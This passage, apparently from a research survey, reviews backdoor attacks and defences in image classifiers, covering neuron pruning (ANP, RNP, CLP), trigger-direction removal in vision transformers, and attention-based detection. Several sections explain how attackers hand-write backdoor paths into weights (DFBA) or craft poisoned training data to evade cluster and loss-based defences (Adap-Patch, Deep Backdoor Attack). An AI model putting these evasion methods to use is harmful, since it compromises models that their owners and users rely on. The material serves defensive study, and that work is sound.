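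Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to activate a backdoor using only clean images, by changing the network. They multiply each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, with a separate δ and ξ for every neuron. An optimiser searches for the values that most increase the loss on clean images, and a budget ε limits how far δ and ξ can move from zero.

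They tried this on three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets patch, and one with an input-aware trigger. With the same budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though no image carried a trigger. The clean network's errors went mainly to a different class.

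The white-square detector described earlier, with 27 weights of 1 and a bias of −26, shows how this can happen. On a fairly bright block whose pixel values sum to 20, it computes 20 − 26 = −6, which the ReLU turns into zero. With ε = 0.4, the optimiser can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The detector then computes 28 − 15.6 = 12.4, a positive output for a block that is not a white square. A shared positive multiplier would leave the output at zero, so the weights and the bias need separate ones.

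Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this sensitivity into a defence. It gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which starts at 1, and minimises

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where L is the loss on clean images and the maximum is over all δ and ξ within the budget. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second makes it hard to provoke. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so most of the weight is on the second term.

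A mask can lower the second term by making a sensitive neuron impossible to activate. If the white-square detector's mask falls to 0, the optimiser can restore the detector's weights to at most 0.4. Even a pure white block then gives only 0.4 × 27 = 10.8, which is too little to overcome the smallest available bias of 15.6. Lowering this mask doesn't increase the first term because the detector was already inactive on clean images.

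ANP alternates between the two searches. In each of 2,000 iterations, it starts from random values of δ and ξ, takes one large step that increases the loss, and then updates the masks. The random start can matter because a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so the optimiser might otherwise miss a dormant detector. In networks with batch normalisation, ANP instead changes each channel's learned scale and shift, since normalisation could cancel changes made before it. Afterwards, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

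With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the patch's attack success rate from 99.97% to 0.45%, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.20%. Without the perturbations, the learned masks didn't come close to zero. Pruning the neurons with the lowest masks eventually disabled the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply at about the same point. The perturbations therefore help mainly by separating backdoor neurons from those the main task needs.

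### RNP: unlearning the clean task first

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes RNP, a three-step method that also works with clean images but changes the network much more.

1. The defender trains the network to get clean images wrong, by raising its loss on them. All the weights can change in this step.
2. The defender freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a mask. Training now lowers the loss on the same clean images, but it can change only the masks.
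3. The defender returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose masks ended up lowest.

Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns the backdoor by raising the loss on images that carry the trigger. RNP's defender has no such images and unlearns the main task instead. Clean images hardly activate a dormant backdoor filter, so this training should damage it less than the filters that classify ships and trucks. When the masks are then trained to restore clean accuracy, the backdoor filters help little and may hinder recovery. Xu and Koffas describe this step as forcing backdoor neurons to be silent for the main task.

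The unlearning step can change each weight separately, but the recovery step can only scale whole filters up or down. The masks therefore can't simply reverse the damage from unlearning and have to weight some filters more heavily than others.

The accompanying repository, *Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"*, uses 500 clean images by default and 20 epochs for recovery. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, RNP pruned 41 neurons and lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.20%.

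### How many channels each method removes

Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18, made up of 4,800 channels and ten output units. The 41 that RNP pruned are less than 1% of these. ANP had to prune more than 5%, or about 240, before the patch's ASR became low. CLP with u = 3 can remove at most 10% of a layer's channels, because at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above their mean. In Xu and Koffas's plots, CLP changed only a few of the 512 channels near the end of the network.

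These counts don't measure the size of the backdoor, as ANP's results with a blended trigger show. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of steps in the search for perturbations. The number of pruned neurons and the ASR didn't move together:

| Budget ε | Steps | Neurons pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
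| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

In the last row, ANP pruned the most neurons but left a much stronger backdoor than when it pruned 233 or 235. Wu and Wang explain that a strong search with a large budget makes many neurons look suspicious, so ANP can no longer pick out the right ones. They also found that when they trained the masks longest, they had to prune about one percentage point more of the network than with shorter training. They suspect that some neurons are sensitive to perturbation but unrelated to the backdoor.

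How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left the ASR at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%. The trigger's effect can depend on a few channels early in the network even if many later channels respond to what those few detect.

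### One test of all four pruning methods

Xu and Koffas applied fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. For the patch attack, the poison rate was 5%. They used each defence's default settings, which gave fine-pruning 2,500 clean images, ANP and RNP 500 each, and CLP none. The DFBA columns are for a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

| Defence | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: ASR | DFBA: clean accuracy | DFBA: ASR |
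|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13% | 100% | 88.99% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.42% | 71.71% | 86.85% | 0.03% |
| ANP | 91.60% | 1.06% | 88.96% | 9.55% |
| CLP | 88.99% | 49.02% | 88.96% | 9.57% |
| RNP | 84.04% | 13.82% | 88.96% | 0.90% |

Only ANP removed the patch backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. CLP lost more than four percentage points of clean accuracy, and the trigger still worked on about half the images, so CLP must have pruned channels that were important for the main task and missed some that carried the backdoor. RNP weakened the backdoor much more than CLP did but lost nine points of clean accuracy. Fine-pruning kept clean accuracy high but left most of the backdoor in place.

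These results are much worse than those in the papers that introduced CLP and RNP. At the same 5% poison rate, Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.42% after CLP. The ASR in the RNP paper was 0.20%, though for a network trained at a 10% poison rate. Results for fine-pruning vary just as widely, with an ASR of 5.34% in Wu and Wang's tests and 2.97% in Zheng and colleagues'. Only ANP's results are similar, with an ASR of 0.45% in its own paper and 1.06% here.

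Part of the difference probably comes from tuning. Zheng and colleagues tuned fine-pruning for its best performance, while Xu and Koffas used the default settings. Tuning doesn't explain CLP's result as easily, because Zheng and colleagues used CLP's default value of u for CIFAR-10. That result may instead reflect differences in the trained networks' weights. CLP compares each channel's norm with the spread in its layer, so a change in training that widens the spread can move a backdoor channel below the threshold.

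CLP's results on other data were also uneven. On German road signs, again with a ResNet-18, it lowered the ASR of the patch from 100% to 0.47% and clean accuracy from 97.19% to 96.38%. On ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the ASR fell only from 91.03% to 64.86%, while clean accuracy dropped from 80.65% to 70.74%. The ImageNet200 test used an InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional design, so it doesn't show whether the photographs or the architecture caused the failure. A poorly chosen threshold u is a plausible cause, since the best u for a VGG-16 was three times the default.

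### Responding to the patch, being needed for it, and being enough

A high TAC is only correlational evidence, so Xu and Koffas tested whether the backdoor needs the high-TAC channels by setting those channels' weights to zero. They tried different thresholds for ten attacks and, for each attack, found one at which the ASR was low and clean accuracy was still high.

The high-TAC channels as a group were therefore necessary for these backdoors but largely unnecessary for the main task. The result doesn't show that each channel in the group was necessary, and obtaining it required both the trigger and a threshold chosen by looking at the outcome. ANP's result supports the same conclusion for the patch without using the trigger or such a threshold. ANP changes the network only by pruning, so the fall in ASR from 99.97% to 0.45% must come from the channels it removed.

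A channel that the backdoor needs may not be sufficient on its own. For example, a patch detector in the first layer has no effect unless later channels carry its signal to the output. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows that one neuron in each layer except the output layer can be enough, where a neuron in a convolutional layer means one filter. Its attack, DFBA, changes a few weights of a trained clean network by hand, without further training or any data.

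The filter in the first layer acts as a switch. The attacker chooses the patch that maximizes its output. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this patch has a 1 wherever the filter's weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The attacker then lowers the bias until the filter responds to this patch and almost nothing else. One filter in each middle layer amplifies the signal. In the output layer, the signal raises the target class's score and lowers all the others.

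Cao and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on every dataset and network they tried, with less than a 3% loss of clean accuracy. The rest of the network was not trained on the trigger, so the path alone must carry the attack. A ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers on its main route, so a path with one channel per layer needs about 17 of its 4,800 channels. The result shows that a very narrow path can be enough, but not that training produces one. The trained road-sign network in *Neural Cleanse*, for example, had other neurons that could carry the attack after the top ones were removed.

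A hand-built path lacks this redundancy, so it is easy to break. Cao and colleagues report that DFBA withstands six defences, including pruning, but in Xu and Koffas's tests every pruning method reduced its ASR to below 10%. ANP, CLP and RNP did so with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The path's filters are inactive on clean images and need large weights to amplify the signal, and these are the features that the pruning methods look for.

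Two of the five fine-tuning methods in the same study left DFBA's ASR at 100%. This fits Cao and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning can't remove a path that clean images don't activate, but plain fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 10.10%.

### Is the identification too noisy?

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trap and Replace* that pruning methods don't reliably identify "infected" neurons, because poisoned images can affect any neuron in the network and a small set of clean images isn't enough to locate all the infected ones. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* also describes accurate identification as a common difficulty for existing methods.

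To test ANP, Wang, Hong and colleagues trained WideResNet-16-1 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten triggers at a 10% poison rate. They gave ANP 2,500 clean images. It worked well on the simple patches, leaving an ASR of 2.64% for a grid and 3.68% for a white square, though clean accuracy fell by three to four percentage points. It did much worse on a smooth pattern spread over the whole image (33.42% ASR) and on a faint perturbation (22.97%).

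The contrast depends on more than whether the trigger is a patch. For the Trojan attack with an optimiser-computed square patch, ANP left an ASR of 23.84% and reduced clean accuracy from 89.64% to 72.06%. For a faint wave pattern, the ASR was only 0.05%. The dataset also matters. On road signs, the ASR for the white square was 12.68%, and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, Wang, Hong and colleagues couldn't get reasonable results from ANP even after careful tuning.

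They also replaced the last two convolutional layers and the output layer, and retrained them from scratch on clean images. The ASR was still 99.99% for the faint perturbation, and between 27% and 52% for the three other triggers in this test. They concluded that the backdoor had infected a large part of the network.

This experiment shows that the backdoor reached into the earlier layers, but not how many channels it used there. In the plot of features from the end of the retained part of the network, automobiles with the faint perturbation lie among the real airplanes. This suggests that a new final part trained to recognise airplanes would label them as airplanes, whether one channel or a hundred had first detected the trigger. None of these four triggers was a plain stamped patch.

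For plain patches, the best evidence that pruning methods are noisy at identifying backdoor channels is CLP's result in Xu and Koffas's comparison, where pruning damaged the main task and still missed much of the backdoor. But ANP's success on similar networks shows that most of the backdoor can be separated from most of the main task, though the separation is hard to find without the trigger.

In their 2025 survey of defences, Abad and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack ten times on a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-100 and a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. They didn't test ANP, CLP or RNP, so the size of the variation may not carry over to those methods. Still, this variation makes single results such as CLP's 49.02% or RNP's 13.82% less certain, because Xu and Koffas's comparison gives one figure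 per defence and no measure of spread.

Abad and colleagues, some of whom worked on that comparison, also found that most defence papers use settings chosen by experiment and give no clear rule for choosing them when the attack is unknown. They recommend either using default settings for every method or putting equal effort into tuning each one. They used defaults, which they concede probably understated what some defences can do.

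An apparent error in a published table adds to the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues list an ASR of 5.40% for ANP against the patch, more than ten times Wu and Wang's figure. In the same table, ANP and an unrelated defence have identical clean accuracy and ASR, to two decimal places, for three of the seven attacks, including the patch. That looks like a copying mistake, so the 5.40% may not be ANP's result.

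Wu and Wang suggest a way to choose settings without knowing the trigger. The defender can plant a BadNets patch in a network of the same kind, tune ANP on it, and then apply the same settings to the suspect network. In their tests, the value of α that worked for the patch also worked for a blended trigger. This method requires an extra training run, and it assumes that the unknown backdoor is encoded in the network in much the same way as the planted one.

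## Vision transformers: the patch as a direction across many neurons

In a convolutional network, the effect of a plain patch often depends on so few channels that pruning them removes it. Vision transformers can instead spread a feature such as "this picture has a white square" over hundreds of the numbers they pass between layers. Researchers have therefore looked for the patch as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across all of these numbers.

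### How a vision transformer processes an image

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a common size, uses tiles of 16×16 pixels and tokens of 768 numbers, so a 224×224 picture gives 14×14 = 196 image tokens. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark the tile's position. It also adds a token called [CLS], which starts out the same for every picture. The final classifier uses only [CLS], so information from a tile has to reach [CLS] to affect the prediction.

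Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture sevenfold to fit this network turns the 3×3 white square into a 21×21 one. It fills the 16×16 tile in the bottom-right corner and extends five pixels into the three neighbouring tiles. The trigger therefore starts out in four of the 196 tokens, with about 58% of its pixels in the corner token.

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, each with two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes weights that add up to 1 across all tokens, then uses them to mix vectors computed from those tokens. It does this in 12 parallel computations called heads, each with its own weights. The second step is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each token separately.

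Leaving out normalisation, both steps add their result to what is already there:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x).

The running total x is called the residual stream. Later blocks multiply it by weight matrices, which can compute any weighted sum of its 768 numbers. A feature therefore doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron, which here means one of those numbers. The network could record the white square by slightly raising 400 of them and lowering the other 368. No single number would look unusual, but a later block could still detect the square clearly from a weighted sum of all 768.

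### The trigger direction

A researcher who has the trigger can find this pattern by comparing clean and stamped versions of the same images. If h(x) is the activation vector at some layer for image x, and T stamps the trigger, the trigger direction is

r = (1/|D|) Σ (h(T(x)) − h(x)),

where the sum runs over the images in a set D. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1.

The trigger-activated change of a channel is also an average over such pairs, but it discards the sign of each change. The direction r keeps the sign, so it captures only the patch's consistent effects. If the patch raises a neuron by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the rest, that neuron adds nothing to r.

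The same definition works in convolutional networks. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* applies it to ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. Passing the direction through the last layer's weights gave a large positive score for the target class and small scores for the others.

Finding a direction proves little on its own, because any change to a set of images, such as making them all brighter, shifts the average activations, even in a network with no backdoor. Researchers therefore have to alter the activations along that direction and check whether the predictions change.

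### Steering and removal

One test, activation steering, changes the activations while the network processes an image. Adding a multiple of r to the activations for a clean ship image should make the network classify it as an airplane, and subtracting r from the activations for a stamped ship image should restore the ship classification. Researchers ran this test on backdoored vision transformers available for download with BackdoorBench. Both adding and subtracting worked across several datasets and attacks.

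The other test, weight orthogonalisation, permanently changes the network. Each block has output matrices that write to the residual stream. For an output matrix W, the researcher substitutes

W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

If W would output the vector v, the new matrix outputs v minus its component along the trigger direction r̂, which has size r̂ᵀv. With two neurons, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (5, 10). The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from v leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. Switching off the second neuron instead would leave (5, 0), which still has a component of 3 along r̂.

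Across 33 networks with an ASR of at least 90% before removal, removal lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and average clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. These averages include several kinds of trigger. The ASR fell below 1% in most of the networks, and a few failures account for much of the remaining 6.7%.

None of the three BadNets networks for CIFAR-100 (60,000 small photographs in 100 classes) reached the 90% threshold, so those averages exclude them. At poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, their ASRs were 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%, and removal lowered them to 0.3%, 0.0% and 0.0%. Small patches seem harder to plant in some transformers than in the convolutional networks described earlier. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a poison rate of 1% failed on the two smaller of three transformers, so the tests used 10%.

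### What removal costs the target class

The next table shows the results of removal on CIFAR-100 at a 5% poison rate. The last column counts how many of the target class's 100 clean test images the network classified correctly before and after removal. BPP is a faint trigger that reduces the number of colours in the picture.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Robust accuracy after | Target-class images recognised |
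|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 78.7% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 91 → 70 |
| Trojan patch | 99.7% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 90 → 0 |
| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 22.8% | 92 → 81 |
| WaNet (warped) | 75.8% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 75 → 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 89 → 74 |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 73 → 38 |

Removing the BadNets patch signal stopped the network from choosing the target class and also raised robust accuracy from 18.7% to 80.7%, close to the clean accuracy of 81.8%. The network had therefore kept enough information about the original picture to classify it correctly once the signal was gone.

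Removal hurt accuracy mainly on the target class, where the network missed 30 of 100 real examples, up from 9. This had little effect on overall clean accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of the test set. Overall accuracy still rose by 0.3 percentage points, partly because the backdoored network had been assigning too many clean images to the target class. The precision figures for that class imply about 67 such mistakes before removal and 2 afterwards.

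This side effect probably occurs because the direction encodes more than the patch. In later layers, the network already represents a stamped ship much like an airplane, so the average difference between stamped and clean images includes features it uses to recognize ordinary airplanes. Removing the direction removes some of those features too.

The network with the Trojan patch no longer recognised its target class at all, so its ASR of zero is weak evidence that the removal worked, although it still classified many stamped images correctly, with a robust accuracy of 55.7%. Removal doesn't always destroy the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet at a 10% poison rate, it lowered the ASR of the Trojan patch from 99.8% to 0.8%, while accuracy on the target class fell from 92% to 88%.

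### From the image tokens to [CLS]

Repeating the steering test at different layers shows roughly where the network holds the trigger signal. If steering [CLS] alone at a given layer changes the prediction, later layers can use the signal from that token. If changing the prediction requires steering all the tokens, the signal still has to travel through the image tokens.

For patches, steering all the tokens starts to work a few layers into the network, and steering [CLS] alone starts to work two or three layers later, around the middle. The network first represents the patch in the image tokens, then copies the signal to [CLS], the token that the classifier uses. With WaNet, SSBA and BPP, the signal reaches [CLS] earlier. These triggers alter the whole picture slightly, so the network can detect them in each tile separately. A white tile could also be part of a white lorry, so the network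 may have to combine the tile's colour with its position to recognise the trigger.

However, the trigger doesn't have to appear exactly where it did in training. *PASTA* (2026) finds that a patch trained in one tile can still work from neighbouring tiles at test time. Training with the patch in several places makes it work over a wider area. A transformer's detector may therefore respond to a region of the picture instead of one exact spot.

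Attention is the only step that can carry the signal from an image token to [CLS]. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much [CLS] attends to each tile. On clean pictures, different heads attended to different areas. A visible patch made nearly all of them attend to the tiles containing the trigger. Faint blended triggers made some heads spread their attention widely and others concentrate on a few tiles.

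Their defence scores this overlap. For every pair of heads in a layer, it computes the cosine similarity of their attention weights, which is 1 if the two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 if they attend to entirely different tiles. It averages these similarities within each layer and uses the highest average as the score. A second score measures how much the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is. The defender flags a picture if either score is more than three standard deviations above its mean on a small set of clean pictures, which can come from an unrelated dataset. Using 128 clean pictures, the defence caught every triggered image from BadCLIP, which uses an optimised patch to attack a model that matches pictures to text, and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean images.

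An optimiser produced all the patches in that test, and in at least one of the attacks its goal was to attract attention. A plain white square might attract less. There is some older evidence for ordinary patches. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), heatmaps of the image regions that matter most to a prediction clearly highlighted a pasted trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024) measures the overlap between the trigger and the highlighted block on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.47 for a ViT-Base, 0.19 for a VGG-16 and 0.07 for a ResNet-18. The attack works on a ResNet too, so the low overlap means that these heatmaps are a poor way to find the trigger, not that the network ignores it.

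*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) uses the same localisation more directly. Dropping some tiles and checking whether the prediction changes detects patch triggers, because the dropped tiles sometimes include the trigger. Shuffling the tiles works better against blended triggers, whose pattern extends across the picture.

### Small pixel changes and the trigger direction

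Adversarial examples provide another way to compare triggers layer by layer. These are images that a network misclassifies because an optimiser has made tiny changes to their pixels. Researchers started from stamped images, let the optimiser change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 3% of its range), and compared the resulting shift in [CLS] with the trigger direction. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean that the shift was exactly opposite to the trigger direction, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

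The table gives the averages for CIFAR-100 at a 5% poison rate, for images that returned to their true class.

| Layer | BadNets patch | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| 9 | −0.64 | −0.74 |
| 11 | −0.77 | −0.74 |

By layer 5, the pixel changes were already cancelling much of WaNet's effect on [CLS], but not the patch's. This fits the steering results, since the patch signal reaches [CLS] later. Pixel changes of 3% can't erase a white square, so the optimiser has to counteract its effect in later layers.

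The contrast is similar when the optimiser starts from clean images. For BadNets, it moved 175 of 3,200 images to the target class, and at layer 6 their shift in [CLS] was almost unrelated to the trigger direction (similarity 0.03). For the 60 images that reached WaNet's target class, the similarity was 0.68. Tiny pixel changes can evidently imitate WaNet's warp, which is itself hard to see, but not BadNets' bright patch. The BadNets similarity rose to 0.27 at layer 11, but near the output any image that the network assigns to the target class will share part of the trigger direction.

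*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that different-looking patterns can activate the same backdoor in convolutional networks. The search for these patterns favours changes that raise the target class's score and move the features along the trigger direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, the new patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, the paper's "backdoor region" includes all features that the final layer assigns to the target class, so when that class is airplane, it also includes the features of ordinary airplane images. Reaching this region is therefore weak evidence that a pattern uses the original backdoor. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a defence only by the trigger used in training.

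### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Steering and removal need the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. The researchers who ran the removal tests also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. The classifier has one row of weights for each class, which defines the direction in [CLS] that raises that class's score. The method multiplies each row by the output matrices of the first few layers and counts how many of the resulting numbers are unusually large. A high count means that early layers write directly along that class's direction. The method flags a network if the highest class count is far above the second highest, relative to the spread among the remaining classes.

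The method needs no images and takes about a minute per network. It easily detected WaNet and BPP for many choices of threshold and number of layers, while SSBA was borderline. It failed on the Trojan patch, which fits the path that a patch signal takes. If early layers record only that a certain tile contains the patch, and later layers turn this into evidence for the target class, the early weights needn't resemble the classifier's. An attacker who controls training could probably hide the other triggers from this test too.

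### One direction and many neurons

Channel pruning can be seen as a special case of orthogonalisation. If r̂ is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for all others, W − r̂r̂ᵀW sets that neuron's row of weights to zero. If r̂ is spread evenly over all 768 neurons, each accounts for 1/768 of its squared length, so switching off 77 of them, about 10%, would leave about 90% of the patch signal along r̂. Orthogonalisation removes the signal completely in both cases, so its success shows that the backdoor depends mostly on one direction, but not how many neurons share that direction.

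This is why a pruning method that works on a ResNet-18 may fail on a transformer. *BadPatches* (2025) tests fine-pruning on V-MoE, a large transformer whose MLPs consist of 32 smaller networks called experts, with a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The trigger was a 12×12 black square in the corner, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Pruning the 30% of expert neurons least active on clean images lowered the ASR only from 63.6% to 62.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.5%. Five epochs of fine-tuning then lowered the ASR to 4.1% and restored clean accuracy to 90.8%.

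*BadPatches* argues that pruning failed because the triggers were on the main object in the picture, where the router sends them to the same experts as ordinary features. That may explain why the paper's own attack survived, but the plain square also survived, and it was in a corner. A simpler explanation is that the neurons handling the square were not among the least active.

Pruning can suppress a patch trigger when what to prune is chosen better. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) trains masks over the embedding dimensions of each block in a ViT-B/16, using a few clean images. On German road signs with a 10% poison rate, the median ASR of the BadNets patch after pruning was 2.2% with two images per class, 6.9% with ten and 4.9% with a hundred. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 4%. The ASR of an input-aware trigger stayed above 67%.

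Pruning can therefore remove a patch from a transformer, but this doesn't mean that the patch occupied only a few neurons. The method usually includes a penalty that limits how much it prunes, but the transformer version omits it because transformers tolerate heavy pruning. Masks that switch off many dimensions can weaken even a widely spread direction, as long as the main task doesn't depend on those dimensions. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) instead retrains the network to push the suspected target class away from the others, then prunes the channels that changed most. This method was tested on both convolutional networks and transformers.

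## Attacks through training data alone that make the trigger slower or less distinct

A data-only attacker controls only which images enter the dataset, what pattern they carry and what labels they have. Several researchers have used this control to hide how early a model learns a backdoor or how distinct the backdoor's features are. The most successful attempts did not use a stamped patch.

### Stamped images that keep their true labels

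In an ordinary patch attack, the attacker relabels every stamped image as an airplane, and in the network's later layers these images form a cluster apart from the real airplanes. Some defences search for this cluster and delete it. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced Adap-Patch, an attack designed to break up the cluster.

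The attacker relabels only a third of the stamped images as "airplane" and leaves the true labels on the rest. A network that classified every stamped image as an airplane would now get most of them wrong, so it has to learn to use the rest of the picture as well as the patch. This also weakens the attack, so the attacker stamps the training images with fainter and more varied patches than those used at test time, when a stronger trigger can outweigh the picture's content.

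On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, Adap-Patch used 150 relabelled images (0.3% of the training set) and 300 with true labels (0.6%). Its attack success rate was 97.5%, compared with 99.9% for a BadNets patch on 150 relabelled images. Clean accuracy was 91.5% for both attacks and 92.0% without poisoning.

Qi and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. For poisoned and clean images with the target label, it was 0.47 with BadNets and 0.09 with Adap-Patch. Four cluster-based defences found 98% to 100% of the relabelled BadNets images. Against Adap-Patch, one found 10% and the other three found none, and the ASR after retraining was still at least 93%.

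A control experiment shows that the poisoned images are hard to detect largely because other stamped images keep their true labels. With the same patches but no correctly labelled stamped images, the ASR was 100%, but two of the four defences found more than 90% of the poisoned images. Even with the correctly labelled images included, the distributions of poisoned and unpoisoned images still differed when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best straight boundary between the two groups.

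### What the disguise costs

The drop in attack success rate (ASR) is clearest for Adap-Blend, a version of the attack that blends a second picture into the image. With 150 relabelled images and no correctly labelled ones, its ASR was 89.0%, and SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences, found 67.3% of the relabelled images. Adding 150 correctly labelled images reduced the share SPECTRE found to 6.9% but lowered the ASR to 76.5%. With 450 correctly labelled images, the ASR was 56.5%.

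How well Adap-Patch works depends on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.4% with a MobileNet-V2 but only 63.6% with a VGG-16. On German road signs, its ASR was 63.1%, compared with 99.5% for BadNets, and one defence still detected 74.4% of the relabelled images but also discarded a quarter of the clean ones. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack needed more visible patches and a total poison rate of 3% to reach an ASR of 85.7%.

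The attacker can't simply make up for this by poisoning more images. The defences became much better at finding the relabelled images when there were 1,000 of them in CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues suggest that the pattern is then so common that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled images.

### Whether Adap-Patch is also learned more slowly

There is reason to expect the network to learn the relabelled images later, though images that are harder to separate by their features aren't always learned later. Suppose a network could detect only whether an image carries a patch. Of the 450 stamped images, 150 have the false label "airplane" and about 30 are real airplanes. The network would do best by giving "airplane" a probability of 180/450 = 0.4 on all of them, so the loss on the relabelled images would be −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If every stamped image had the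 label "airplane", the patch alone could bring the loss close to zero. With Adap-Patch, the loss can't fall below ABL's usual threshold of 0.5 until the network uses other parts of the picture or memorises individual images.

Qi and colleagues tested the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. None of the 500 isolated images was an Adap-Patch poison. But with the ordinary BadNets patch, only 4.2% of the isolated images, or about 21, were poisoned. Even a perfect ranking could have reached only 30%, because there were 150 poisoned images to find.

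A random draw would contain 0.3% poisoned images, so the network seems to have learned some of the BadNets images early and none of the Adap-Patch ones. This hints that it learns Adap-Patch more slowly, but ABL had already failed against the plain patch at this poison rate. The test therefore doesn't show that ABL would fail to isolate Adap-Patch images under conditions where it normally works.

### Why some poisoned images speed each other up

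Guan, Sun and colleagues, in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, studied learning speed directly. They call the rapid drop in the loss on poisoned images early fitting, and they trace it to how much training on one image helps with another. For a small gradient step on image a, the loss on image b falls by about

η ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(b),

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both images.

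Let r_pp be the average help that one poisoned image gives another, r_cc the average between clean images, and r_pc the average between a poisoned and a clean image. At a poison rate ρ, the drop in loss on poisoned images exceeds the drop on clean images by

ρ r_pp − (1 − ρ) r_cc + (1 − 2ρ) r_pc.

At ρ = 10%, ignoring the last term, poisoned images are learned faster if they help each other more than nine times as much as clean images help each other. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because most pairs of clean images come from different classes and may help each other very little. In a test with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the first term was by far the largest in the early epochs, which supports Zhu and colleagues' argument that the gradients of stamped images add up.

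Guan and colleagues then examine where in the network this mutual help arises. For a simplified, fully connected network with a single output, they write the product of the two gradients as a sum over layers. Each layer's term is the similarity of the two images' activations entering that layer, multiplied by the similarity of the gradients coming back to it. A white square makes stamped images alike from the first layers onward, so it can enlarge the terms for nearly every layer, while a trigger that only the deep layers detect can enlarge only the last few terms.

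Their measurements in a convolutional network fit this account. BadNets images were much more alike than clean images from the shallow layers onward, while images with WaNet's warp stood out only in deep layers. But their similarity score is an inner product, which also rises when activations get larger. The layer-by-layer derivation doesn't cover convolutional networks either, so the link between similarity and speed is partly a hypothesis.

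### Deep Backdoor Attack

Guan and colleagues used this analysis to design Deep Backdoor Attack, whose poisoned images are meant to become alike only in deep layers. The attacker uses a network trained on clean data to generate patterns that strongly activate some of its deep neurons. The patterns differ from image to image, so the shallow layers have no common feature to learn. The attacker blends each pattern into the whole image instead of stamping a patch.

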